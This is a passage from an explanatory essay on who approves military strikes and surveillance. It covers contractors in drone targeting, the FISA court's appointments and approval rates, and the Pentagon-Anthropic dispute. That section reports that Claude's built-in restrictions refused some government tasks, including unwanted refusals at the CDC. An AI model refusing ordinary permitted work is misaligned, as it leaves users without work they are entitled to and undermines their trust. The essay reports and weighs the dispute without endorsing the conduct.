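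Reassignment is easier to overlook than dismissal because the person keeps the same rank and pay. The administration has moved military lawyers into temporary civilian jobs as prosecutors and immigration judges. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the practice, as Novelly (2026) reported in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*. The provision was not designed to protect lawyers who object to strikes. A rule with that purpose could fix the length of an approver's posting and require someone outside the chain of command to agree to an early transfer. Armies would lose some flexibility under such a rule, and they often need to move people quickly when a war starts.

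A ruler can also fill a post with an acting official instead of a permanent one. Major General Rebecca Vernon, the Air Force's deputy top lawyer, became acting head of its legal corps after Hegseth fired Plummer. She stepped away in October 2025. In December the corps still had only an acting head, and the deputy's post was vacant. An acting official who hopes for the permanent job has a strong reason not to annoy the person who makes the nomination.

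A 1998 law generally limits acting service to 210 days in many civilian posts that need Senate confirmation, although an acting official may stay longer while a nomination is pending. Anyone drafting a similar limit for approvers would need to decide whether strikes stop when the time runs out. As with an empty seat on a panel, letting strikes continue would reward a president for leaving the post vacant, but stopping them would let a hostile Senate halt every strike by confirming nobody.

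## What changes when contractors do the work?

Before the colonel sees footage of the truck, someone else has probably watched it for hours and reported what the driver was doing. That person may work for a private company, and so may the engineer who maintains the targeting software. The company hires them and can fire them, so the rules for appointing and removing officers don't cover them.

### Analysts, engineers and people-finders

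In 2015 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, looked into who watched American drone video and identified ten companies that had supplied the Pentagon with imagery analysts in the previous five years (*The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars*). American drones and spy planes were then collecting 1,100 hours of video a day, more than the military's own staff could handle, according to Sustainable Security's *Expanding Contracting* (2015).

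About one in ten of the people processing this material were civilians, including some government employees. Contractors were more concentrated in special operations. *Reaping the rewards* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2015) found that one company had 202 staff embedded in the Air Force's special operations command under a 2007 contract, and that its successor had to supply 187 analysts. These figures are more than a decade old and leave out the CIA, whose contracts are secret.

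The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with software, and it has since grown into a wider system that also supports targeting and planning. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir. In May 2025, when the system had more than 20,000 users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using the system in exercises had matched a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but if the ratio is even roughly right, far fewer soldiers now see each target before a strike, and Palantir's engineers influence what those soldiers see.

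Immigration agencies also pay companies to find people. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for software that helps it choose and track people to deport. The Intercept reported that the agency asked companies that autumn to trace immigrants' addresses in batches of 10,000 names and suggested bonuses for good performance. An investigator paid this way would lose money by declining to look for someone.

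### What officials must do themselves

A 1998 American statute defines "inherently governmental" functions as those so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Procurement rules list examples, such as commanding troops and directing intelligence operations, and White House guidance from 2011 added combat. But the statute generally excludes gathering information for officials and advising them. A company's analyst may therefore report that the truck driver has a rifle, and even recommend a strike, as long as an officer gives the order.

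An analyst can still strongly influence what the officer decides. One contractor, whom the Bureau calls John, worked as a "screener" at Hurlburt Field, an air base in Florida. Screeners typed what they saw into a chat channel that the drone's crew read at another base. John said anything suggesting hostility was hard to take back, because the crew read it "in the most hostile way". He compared himself to someone who phones the police about a dangerous man. The caller can't arrest anyone, but the police arrive expecting a threat.

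John's influence was weaker at the end of the process. He said the crew might bypass the screener when events moved fast. Another contractor said that video analysts could tell the crew to abort a strike in some circumstances. Neither account describes a rule that required the analyst's agreement, so these contractors advised the crew but did not approve strikes.

Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, called the legal framework "mushy". He was comfortable with a few contractors among many people watching the same target, but not with a contractor telling a commander where the target was, unless the commander could check the data personally. Laura Dickinson, a law professor who studies military contracting, worried that the ban on contractors making targeting decisions would become meaningless if their share of the staff grew much larger. The Air Force replied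 that its own personnel supervised contractors continuously.

Blanchard's condition is harder to meet with software like Maven, because a commander can rewatch a video clip but can't easily check why a program ranked one truck above a hundred others.

### The Uruzgan convoy

Early on February 21, 2010, three vehicles were driving towards an American special forces team in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed them for more than three hours, while screeners at Hurlburt Field, led by a contractor, watched the same video.

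The screeners reported men of military age, but also possible children. The crew didn't want to believe the report of children, and one member complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not rifles. By the time the information reached the team on the ground, the children were being described as adolescents or teenagers. The captain in command there concluded that the convoy was a threat and approved an attack. Army helicopters fired on the convoy, killing as many as 23 civilians.

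Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the operation for the US Army, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew and failures at the command posts that should have supervised it. Being in uniform and subject to military discipline did not make the crew careful. The screeners had raised the best reason to wait but could not insist on waiting.

A rule could have given screeners the power to delay a planned strike. If any of them reported children, a senior officer would have had to review the video before the strike could go ahead. In Uruzgan the convoy was still some miles from the team, so there was probably time for a review. But the rule would also have let a company's employee delay help to soldiers who believed they were about to come under attack.

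### Would a contractor be more willing to refuse?

If a rule did require an analyst's consent, a government would have to decide whether the analyst should be an officer or a company employee. Their positions differ in several ways:

| | Officer | Company employee |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them? | Superiors can reassign them at once, but dismissal from the military is harder | The employer, often without giving a reason, and the Pentagon can press for it |
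| What law binds them? | Military law, which makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order | Their contract and ordinary criminal law, with military law applying in some operations abroad |
| Whom can they tell? | Superiors, inspectors general, Congress | Company managers, contract officials, inspectors general, Congress |
| What can refusing cost them? | Career, pension, possibly prison | Job, possibly their security clearance |

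The last row gives a reason to prefer the contractor. An analyst in Florida who walks away from the screen has probably broken an employment contract, whereas an officer who does the same may face a court-martial. Many analysts could find similar work, since the Bureau found that they often moved from one company to the next as contracts changed hands. Blanchard said commanders preferred people in uniform because the commanders felt they had authority over them. Having less authority over contractors is an advantage if the approver is meant to be a check on the ruler.

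When contractors are easy to replace, the threat of losing their jobs can make them comply without punishment. John said that knowing "you can get fired" motivated contractors, and a former Air Force programme manager said that the service would quickly replace a contractor who wasn't "measuring up". The company also has a reason to send agreeable people, because it wants the contract renewed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer would refuse an abusive order 20% of the time and can't be replaced that night. A contractor who doesn't fear prison might refuse 30% of the time. But if the company can send one replacement before the target leaves, the order is blocked only if both contractors refuse, which happens 9% of the time. With two replacements, that falls below 3%. The contractor's greater freedom to refuse therefore does little to stop abusive orders unless the first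 refusal is final.

Contractors and officers may also think more alike than the table suggests, since almost all the analysts the Bureau described had served in the military.

### When the company itself refuses

A company can refuse work on behalf of all its staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let its contract expire, but the project continued with other suppliers.

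A larger dispute began in late 2025 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

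Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic's product was dangerous, and the second that the military needed it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

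### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Anthropic set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude but was not an approver, because it could not stop a particular action. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found no rebuttal to the company's evidence that it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not change a model or shut it down once it was installed. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic might never have known. It could have enforced the terms only by going to court or ending the relationship.

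Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the arrangement would have made company executives approvers, but only for uses the contract otherwise prohibited.

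A model can also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a different version and tested each new model before approving it. Testing should reveal many unwanted refusals, but it can't cover every situation that might come up in a war.

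### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled almost entirely for the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the law behind it, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

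The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had good reason to exclude Claude. Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing government tasks, and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work as needed. Lin had given that dispute little weight because it began with a comment by one Anthropic executive, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

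The two laws differ, so both courts could be right about what each one allows, but they also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected a contract term. Lin pointed to how far the measures went beyond military contracts. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

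Perhaps the refusal caused the break, and anger at the publicity made the response so harsh. The Washington court reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, which the contract dispute could plausibly have motivated. The dispute is a much weaker explanation for an order to agencies that have nothing to do with war.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stood in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

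### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The government's argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If Congress has made a use of force lawful, a supplier that forbids it replaces the legislature's judgment with its own. Another company might set a limit that Anthropic's defenders would oppose, such as refusing to let its software help defend an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

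*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a supplier can also gain influence unintentionally, by building in restrictions, changing the model or being able to withdraw it. The military may also be unable to see why a model refused a request, and its staff may gradually adapt their work to what the product allows. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. A Lawfare commentary raises part of the same concern. It argues that the designation has serious legal problems, but that Claude's reliability as a military supply is worrying from the government's side.

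Anthropic answered that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and a developer may know more about its model's reliability than its customer does. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly political, since it argued that the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to control operations would be unlikely to do.

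That offer also shows why one supplier's refusal is a weak check on a ruler. Suppose five companies sell a good enough model, and each has an even chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. The Pentagon needs only one to agree, so all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A supplier has a veto only when nobody else can do the job, which is also when the government's objection to that veto is most serious.

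A government can also choose suppliers the way a ruler chooses officers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term, which screens out companies that insist on limits. Companies can also see that refusing may be expensive, because Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. No official appoints Anthropic's chief executive, which gives the company some independence from the ruler, but a company that relies on government contracts has much less.

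Wei and Shu would have the military treat models as replaceable parts and leave final approval to designated officials. This would protect a government from its suppliers but would not protect anyone from the government, because the ruler might choose all of those officials. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, they would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and voters could remove the legislators who set them.

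## What does the US surveillance court show about giving one person all the appointments?

Giving officials the final say over a strike does little to restrain a ruler who also picks the officials. One remedy is to let someone outside the ruler's control pick them. The United States has done this for spying since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after investigating wiretapping abuses by the executive branch. The court decides whether the government may tap phones or search homes inside the country to gather foreign intelligence. Most surveillance of this kind needs its judges' approval, though they do not rule on the use of force.

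The Chief Justice of the United States alone chooses the court's eleven members from judges who already sit on federal trial courts. Neither the president nor the Senate has a role in the choice. Members serve a single term of up to seven years alongside their ordinary work. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1803*, sets few limits on whom the Chief Justice can choose. The judges must come from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits, which are regional groups of courts, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington, D.C.

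The court's members hold their ordinary judgeships for life, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't end their careers or cut their pay. This makes them less exposed to the ruler's rewards and punishments than any officer or contractor. But their decisions may not be statistically independent, because the same person chose them all.

### How an application becomes an order

When the FBI wants to tap the phone of someone it suspects of working for a foreign spy service, Justice Department lawyers send the court a draft application at least seven days before they want a decision. Lawyers on the court's staff read it and raise questions, and the judge may tell the department that the draft will fail. The department can then add facts, ask for less or give up. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final version. One judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the suspect is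 an agent of a foreign power and uses that phone. The suspect doesn't know about the application, and usually nobody argues against the government.

In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply within seven days.

If the judge refuses, the government can't take the same application to another member. It can only appeal to a Court of Review, whose three judges the Chief Justice also picks. This rule stops the government from shopping around for a judge, the way staff in the earlier example could try the day-shift colonel after the night-shift colonel said no.

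Under Section 702, which Congress added to the law in 2008, agencies can collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want, and the court reviews the rules for collecting it about once a year. The intelligence director's office estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (ODNI, 2026) that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025. Individual orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people that year, according to the Department of Justice (2026). So for the great majority of targets, agency staff choose whom to surveil under procedures the judges have approved.

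### Do Chief Justices favour their own party?

During the final debate on the law in October 1978, Representative Allen Ertel, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned that a Chief Justice "can appoint people who have his predisposition". *The Judicial Appointment Power of the Chief Justice* (Ruger, 2004) quotes a senator who opposed a similar power in 1910 for the same reason. He doubted that the founders of the Republican Party would have trusted Roger Taney with it, the Chief Justice who wrote the pro-slavery Dred Scott decision.

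Chief Justices have long moved judges temporarily between ordinary courts. Ruger explains that these courts hear all sorts of cases, so a Chief Justice can't predict which issues a reassigned judge will decide. When appointing judges to a surveillance court, however, a Chief Justice knows exactly what they will rule on. Ruger reviewed more than 100 appointments to special courts by Warren Burger and William Rehnquist, the two Chief Justices from 1969 to 2005, and concluded that they had at least occasionally used the power to advance their own preferences.

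Political scientist Maxwell Palmer, in *Does the Chief Justice Make Partisan Appointments to Special Courts and Panels?* (2016), simulated the appointments of a Chief Justice who ignored party. Such a Chief Justice would have had less than a 1% chance of putting as many Republican appointees on the surveillance court as the actual Chief Justices did over 36 years. "Republican appointee" here means a judge whom a Republican president first put on the federal bench. All three Chief Justices in that period were Republican appointees themselves. Palmer also found that they were not selecting judges by age, experience, sex, caseload or semi-retired status, any of which might have produced the imbalance by accident.

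Of the 47 judges who had served before the eleven members of May 2015, about 31 were Republican appointees. By a rough calculation, if half of all eligible judges had been Republican appointees, picking 47 at random would have produced at least 31 of them about 2% of the time. If 60% had been, the chance would have been about a quarter. Republican presidents held office for 20 of the 24 years from 1969 to 1993, so a fair comparison has to use the judges who were available rather than assume an even split.

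Palmer's result is good evidence that chance alone doesn't explain the selections, but it doesn't show that the Chief Justices meant to favour a party. They may have chosen judges they knew and trusted, or judges at ease with secret work, and found more such judges among Republican appointees. To someone the FBI wiretaps with the court's approval, the motive matters less than whether these judges approve more surveillance than others would.

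Nobody has shown that Republican appointees or former prosecutors on the court side with the government, though critics expect them to. Russell Wheeler, who studies the federal courts, counted both groups in Brookings' *Changing composition of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2015). Republican appointees rose from 60% of Burger's choices to 71% of those that John Roberts, Chief Justice since 2005, had made by then. Former prosecutors fell from 73% to 59%. Wheeler warned against reading much into such small numbers, and he found links between the judges' backgrounds and the court's decisions "hard to establish". Most rulings are secret, and the official statistics don't show how often each judge refuses an application.

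The court's membership has changed since May 2015, but it still has eight Republican appointees among its eleven members. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Current and Past Members* (2026) shows that three judges joined on May 19, 2026, the day Carl Nichols became presiding judge. George W. Bush appointed five of the eight to the federal bench and Donald Trump three, including Nichols. Barack Obama appointed two of the other members and Joe Biden one. Roberts chose all eleven for the surveillance court, as any Chief Justice will have done after seven years in office.

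Some cases suggest that party is a poor guide to how these judges rule. In 2002 the surveillance court ruled against John Ashcroft, the Republican attorney general, and reported that officials had given it false information in more than 75 applications. Three judges on the Court of Review then ruled for the government. Rehnquist had chosen the judges on both courts. In October 2025 Karin Immergut, a current member whom Trump made a federal judge, blocked him from sending the National Guard to Portland while she was sitting in her regular court.

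The lack of an opposing side in court may be a bigger problem than the judges' party. In 2016 and 2017, four of the court's judges, all Republican appointees, approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Having four judges provided little protection because each relied on the same flawed account. The judges also normally sit alone, so no colleague from the other party could act as a whistleblower, as one might on a three-judge appeals panel.

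### Why approval rates mislead

Critics who call the court a rubber stamp usually cite its approval rate. Palmer refers to a 2013 count by the magazine Mother Jones, which found that the court had rejected 0.03% of requests since 1979, or about a dozen against almost 34,000 approvals. In 2017 alone, the court fully denied 26 of roughly 1,600 applications, according to official figures.

The court may have become stricter, but the method of counting had also changed. The older figures covered only final applications. If a judge indicated that a draft would fail and the department dropped it, the refusal left no trace. A 2015 law required the courts' own administrators to publish figures, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a draft as denied if the government gives up on it after learning that the judge would not grant it. Its recent figures for wiretaps and physical searches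 are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified by the court | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

In 2025 the judges changed or refused 39% of what the government proposed, up from 26% in 2024, when one application was still pending at the end of the year. The Justice Department's count for 2025 includes only final applications. By that count, the court approved all 250 requests involving electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, or 3%. Both counts are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second would think the judges had hardly intervened.

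Even the fuller count misses some of the judges' influence, because it leaves out cases where the government rewrote its application, for example by adding evidence, without changing the order it wanted. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators that during three months of 2013 the government had substantially revised 24.4% of its requests in response to the court's questions.

A low refusal rate can mean that judges approve anything, or that officials bring only strong cases because they expect a careful reading. A high rate can mean strict judges or careless applications. A colonel's 99% approval rate for strikes would be just as ambiguous. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to check a sample of the files, as the inspector general did in the Page case.

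The judges do sometimes refuse government requests. In a published ruling from January 2025, the court refused to let the government use a particular surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet the law's requirements, according to a heavily limited public account from ODNI (2025). But in both 2024 and 2025 the judges modified many more requests than they denied in full, so the court probably restrains the government mostly by narrowing its plans rather than stopping them.

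### Going around the court

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to monitor some Americans' international communications without orders from the court. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. James Robertson, one of the court's judges, resigned a few days later, apparently in protest.

The agency bypassed the court by no longer asking for its consent in these cases, so Bush did not need to replace Robertson or influence Rehnquist's appointments. Better appointments would not have helped. A law can make such a bypass illegal, as the surveillance law arguably did here, but someone still has to discover the bypass and be able to stop it.

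### Who else could choose the judges?

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the court had secretly allowed the agency to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Members of Congress then proposed several ways to take the appointments away from the Chief Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* (2014) examined whether they would be constitutional:

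| Who would choose | How it would work | Main constitutional problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chief judges of the 13 circuits | Each proposes a judge from the circuit. If the Chief Justice declines, the chief judge offers two more, and the Chief Justice must take one | Probably none, though there are few precedents |
| The president, with the Senate's consent | As for other federal judges, but for a fixed term | Federal judges must have life tenure. Members would keep their original posts for life, so courts would probably accept this |
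| Congressional leaders, alongside the Chief Justice | Leaders pick most of the members | Congress may not appoint officials who exercise significant government authority |

Presidential appointment would probably survive in court, but it would let the president choose the people meant to restrain the president, subject only to confirmation by a Senate that the president's party may control. Selection by congressional leaders could give both parties seats, but it is the proposal most likely to be unconstitutional.

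The circuit plan looks best on both counts. Seniority largely determines who becomes a circuit's chief judge, so no president or Chief Justice could easily install 13 friendly appointers. To estimate the benefit with the earlier model, suppose a president submits ten abusive applications, each to a different judge, and each judge has the invented 20% chance of refusing. If ten appointers each chose one of those judges independently, the chance that all ten applications succeed would be 11%. If a single appointer with an 80% chance of wanting compliant judges chose them all, it would be 80%. Both courts would refuse two of the ten applications on average, but the single appointer's court would usually refuse none.

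In practice the gain would be smaller, since judges in different circuits have similar training and read the same government filings. The plan would not add a veto either, because one judge would still decide each application. As another way to spread the power, Ruger suggested giving it to a group such as the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. The judiciary objected to taking the choice away from the Chief Justice. Wheeler argued that before making a major change, Congress should satisfy itself that the existing method was bad enough to justify one and could not correct itself. Congress passed none of the three bills.

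### Outside advisers and the dispute over Section 702

Congress instead tried to give the judges a second point of view. The 2015 law requires the court to appoint an outside adviser, called an *amicus curiae* or "friend of the court", when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. An adviser may argue for privacy or explain a technology. In 2024 the surveillance court and the Court of Review made seven appointments, involving five people, and never declined to make one that the law called for.

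The advisers can't block an order, so they are not approvers. The presiding judges of the two courts, whom the Chief Justice appoints, choose the pool of advisers who argue before them. Advisers must be eligible for access to classified information, so the officials who grant clearances can also influence the choice. Still, an adviser can point out a weakness that the government's lawyers left out, which might have helped in the Page case if the law had required an adviser.

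A 2024 law responded more directly to that case. Under the law, according to ODNI's report, officials must certify that applications are accurate and include evidence that favours the target. The court must appoint lawyers to review many of these applications. The judge who first approved surveillance of an American must generally hear each request to extend it. A judge who knows the file may notice that months of wiretaps have turned up nothing, but may also be reluctant to admit that the first approval was a mistake.

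That law renewed Section 702 for only two years, and Congress let it expire in June 2026, partly because of a dispute over an appointment outside the court. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a close ally who worked on mortgage policy, as acting director of national intelligence, one of the two officials who certify surveillance under Section 702. The backlash prevented the renewal, according to NHPR's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* (2026). Legislators apparently did not think the court would be enough of a safeguard if a loyalist ran the intelligence agencies.

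The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had renewed its approval in March for another year (Bloomberg Law, *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms*, 2026). Agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. In November, some supporters wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took over Congress (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first, such as a warrant requirement (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

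Reformers have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected messages for information about an American. The FBI used 7,413 such search terms in 2025, and three other agencies used 7,724. If even a tenth of those needed the surveillance court's approval, the court's caseload would grow several times over. The Chief Justice's choice of judges would then matter more, but the 2026 debate has centred on warrants rather than on who appoints the judges.

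### A court for drone strikes

In September 2011 an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist, in Yemen. No court had reviewed the decision. In February 2013, at the Senate hearing on John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of a court for drone strikes modelled on the surveillance court. Officials would have to show a judge, in secret, that a person was a lawful target before putting them on a kill list.

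The appeal of having federal judges approve strikes is that a president can't dismiss them. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, few other officials who could do that job would have comparable protection from dismissal.

James Robertson, the judge who had resigned in 2005, argued against the idea in The Washington Post. He wrote that federal judges exist to settle disputes between opposing sides, not to give the government advance permission to kill. President Obama said in May 2013 that a special court would bring a third branch of government into the decision but would raise serious constitutional questions about the powers of presidents and judges. A president could argue that because the Constitution makes him commander in chief, no judge may veto an attack in wartime. That argument is strongest for attacks on a battlefield and weaker for a planned killing far from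 one, especially if the target is a citizen.

Getting a judge's approval before a strike could take too long. The surveillance court normally sees a draft a week in advance, but the truck in the earlier example might be gone in minutes. The emergency procedure for wiretaps would not solve this, because a judge who later disagrees can end a wiretap but can't undo a strike. Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in March 2013 that commanders must keep reassessing a target until the last moment, while judges usually rule on a fixed set of facts. A court could still review a list of named people, or the legal case for a long campaign such as the boat strikes, which the administration spent weeks preparing.

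Some opponents preferred other forms of review. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, proposed a "court" inside the executive branch, where lawyers would argue both sides before the president's senior security advisers. This would add the missing opposing side, but the president could dismiss everyone on the panel. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, favoured letting victims' families sue for damages. Judges would then hear both sides, but only after the killing.

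Congress never created a court to approve targets. If it did now, the judges could not examine every target that software proposes in a large campaign. They might instead approve the software's targeting rules once a year, as the surveillance court does under Section 702. The officers on duty would then decide on each target, and the president could still influence who those officers were.

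## Do opposition nominees and supermajority votes keep an approval body mixed?

The president has no part in choosing the surveillance court, but one person still picks every judge. Another remedy is to make political rivals share the choice. A *reserved seat* belongs to the opposition, which usually names who fills it. A *party cap* limits how many members may come from one party. A *supermajority rule* requires more than a simple majority for each appointment, often two thirds of the votes.

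These rules would put different people on the five-member strike panel imagined earlier. If two seats were reserved for the opposition, it could send the president's fiercest critics. If no party could hold more than three seats, the president could still choose all five members, as long as two of them belonged to another party or none. If appointments needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature, each side could reject the other's candidates. The panel might fill up with moderates, or the parties might trade, each accepting some of the other's partisans.

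### How many opponents does a coalition need?

In a chamber of 600 seats, a governing coalition needs this many opposition votes to appoint someone:

| Votes required | Coalition with 330 seats | Coalition with 400 seats |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (301) | 0 | 0 |
| Three fifths (360) | 30 | 0 |
| Two thirds (400) | 70 | 0 |
| Three quarters (450) | 120 | 50 |

Under the two-thirds rule, a coalition with 399 seats still has to win over one opponent, but with one more seat it can fill every post alone.

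The coalition can also get the 70 votes without the main opposition party. If a small party has 70 seats, the coalition can offer it a ministry or a railway line in exchange for its votes. A higher threshold makes such deals harder, but it also lets a smaller minority block every nominee.

### Germany's commission and its parliament

Germany's G10 Commission, named after the article of the constitution that protects private communication (Article 10), reviews requests by the intelligence agencies to open mail and tap phones. The commission is independent and takes no instructions, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2014). Its members are approvers because a ministry must cancel any surveillance order they reject.

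A panel of legislators that oversees the agencies hears the government's views, then appoints the commission for one parliamentary term. The Bundestag, the lower house, elects that panel, and each candidate needs a majority of all its members, or 316 of 630 since the 2025 election.

No law reserves a seat on the Bundestag's parliamentary control panel for the opposition. *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025) lists the nine people the parties nominated in June 2025. Five came from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, two from the far-right AfD, and one each from the Greens and the Left. Das Parlament reported that the Bundestag elected six of them and rejected the AfD and Left candidates. The AfD is the largest opposition party, with almost a quarter of the Bundestag's seats.

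The majority had a reason to keep the AfD out, since the panel sees the agencies' secrets and the domestic intelligence agency had been investigating the party as a suspected extremist group. But the governing parties had 328 votes, enough to exclude the Greens as well. An opposition party that sits on the panel by custom can lose its place whenever the majority decides it is unfit. In the 1980s the Greens were shut out of a committee on intelligence budgets, and the constitutional court upheld their exclusion in 1986. They had a seat on the oversight panel by the mid-1990s, and the AfD had one from 2017 to 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025).

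Even a mixed commission needs information and staff. The G10 Commission asked Germany's constitutional court for access to a list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given to German intelligence, but the court ruled that the commission had no standing (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2016). An older policy brief by Wetzling argued that the commission lacked the resources and expertise to check how the agencies handled the data they collected.

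Since a constitutional court ruling in 1994, the German government has needed the Bundestag's consent to send armed troops abroad. An ordinary majority is enough, and one vote covers a whole mission rather than each strike. In November 2001, some members of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed joining the American campaign after the September 11 attacks. Schröder tied the deployment to a vote of confidence, so rejecting it would have meant bringing down their own government. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

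### Judges instead of parties

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom rely mainly on judicial experience to keep approvers independent. A Dutch minister who authorises hacking or wiretapping by the intelligence agencies must send the decision to a three-person committee, the TIB. Two members have long judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. The agencies normally can't act until the committee finds the minister's decision lawful.

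Three senior officials, including the president of the Supreme Court, recommend candidates for the committee. The lower house makes nominations by an ordinary majority, and the government appoints members from those nominees for six years, renewable once. A governing coalition could favour its own side, but it would have to start from a list that others had drawn up.

Like the American surveillance court, the Dutch committee, the TIB, mostly narrows what agencies do. In its report for 2025, it counted 4,615 requests and found 206 (4.5%) unlawful. The agencies later won approval for almost 70% of those after revising them, for example by targeting fewer people. That left 60 lasting refusals, or about one a week.

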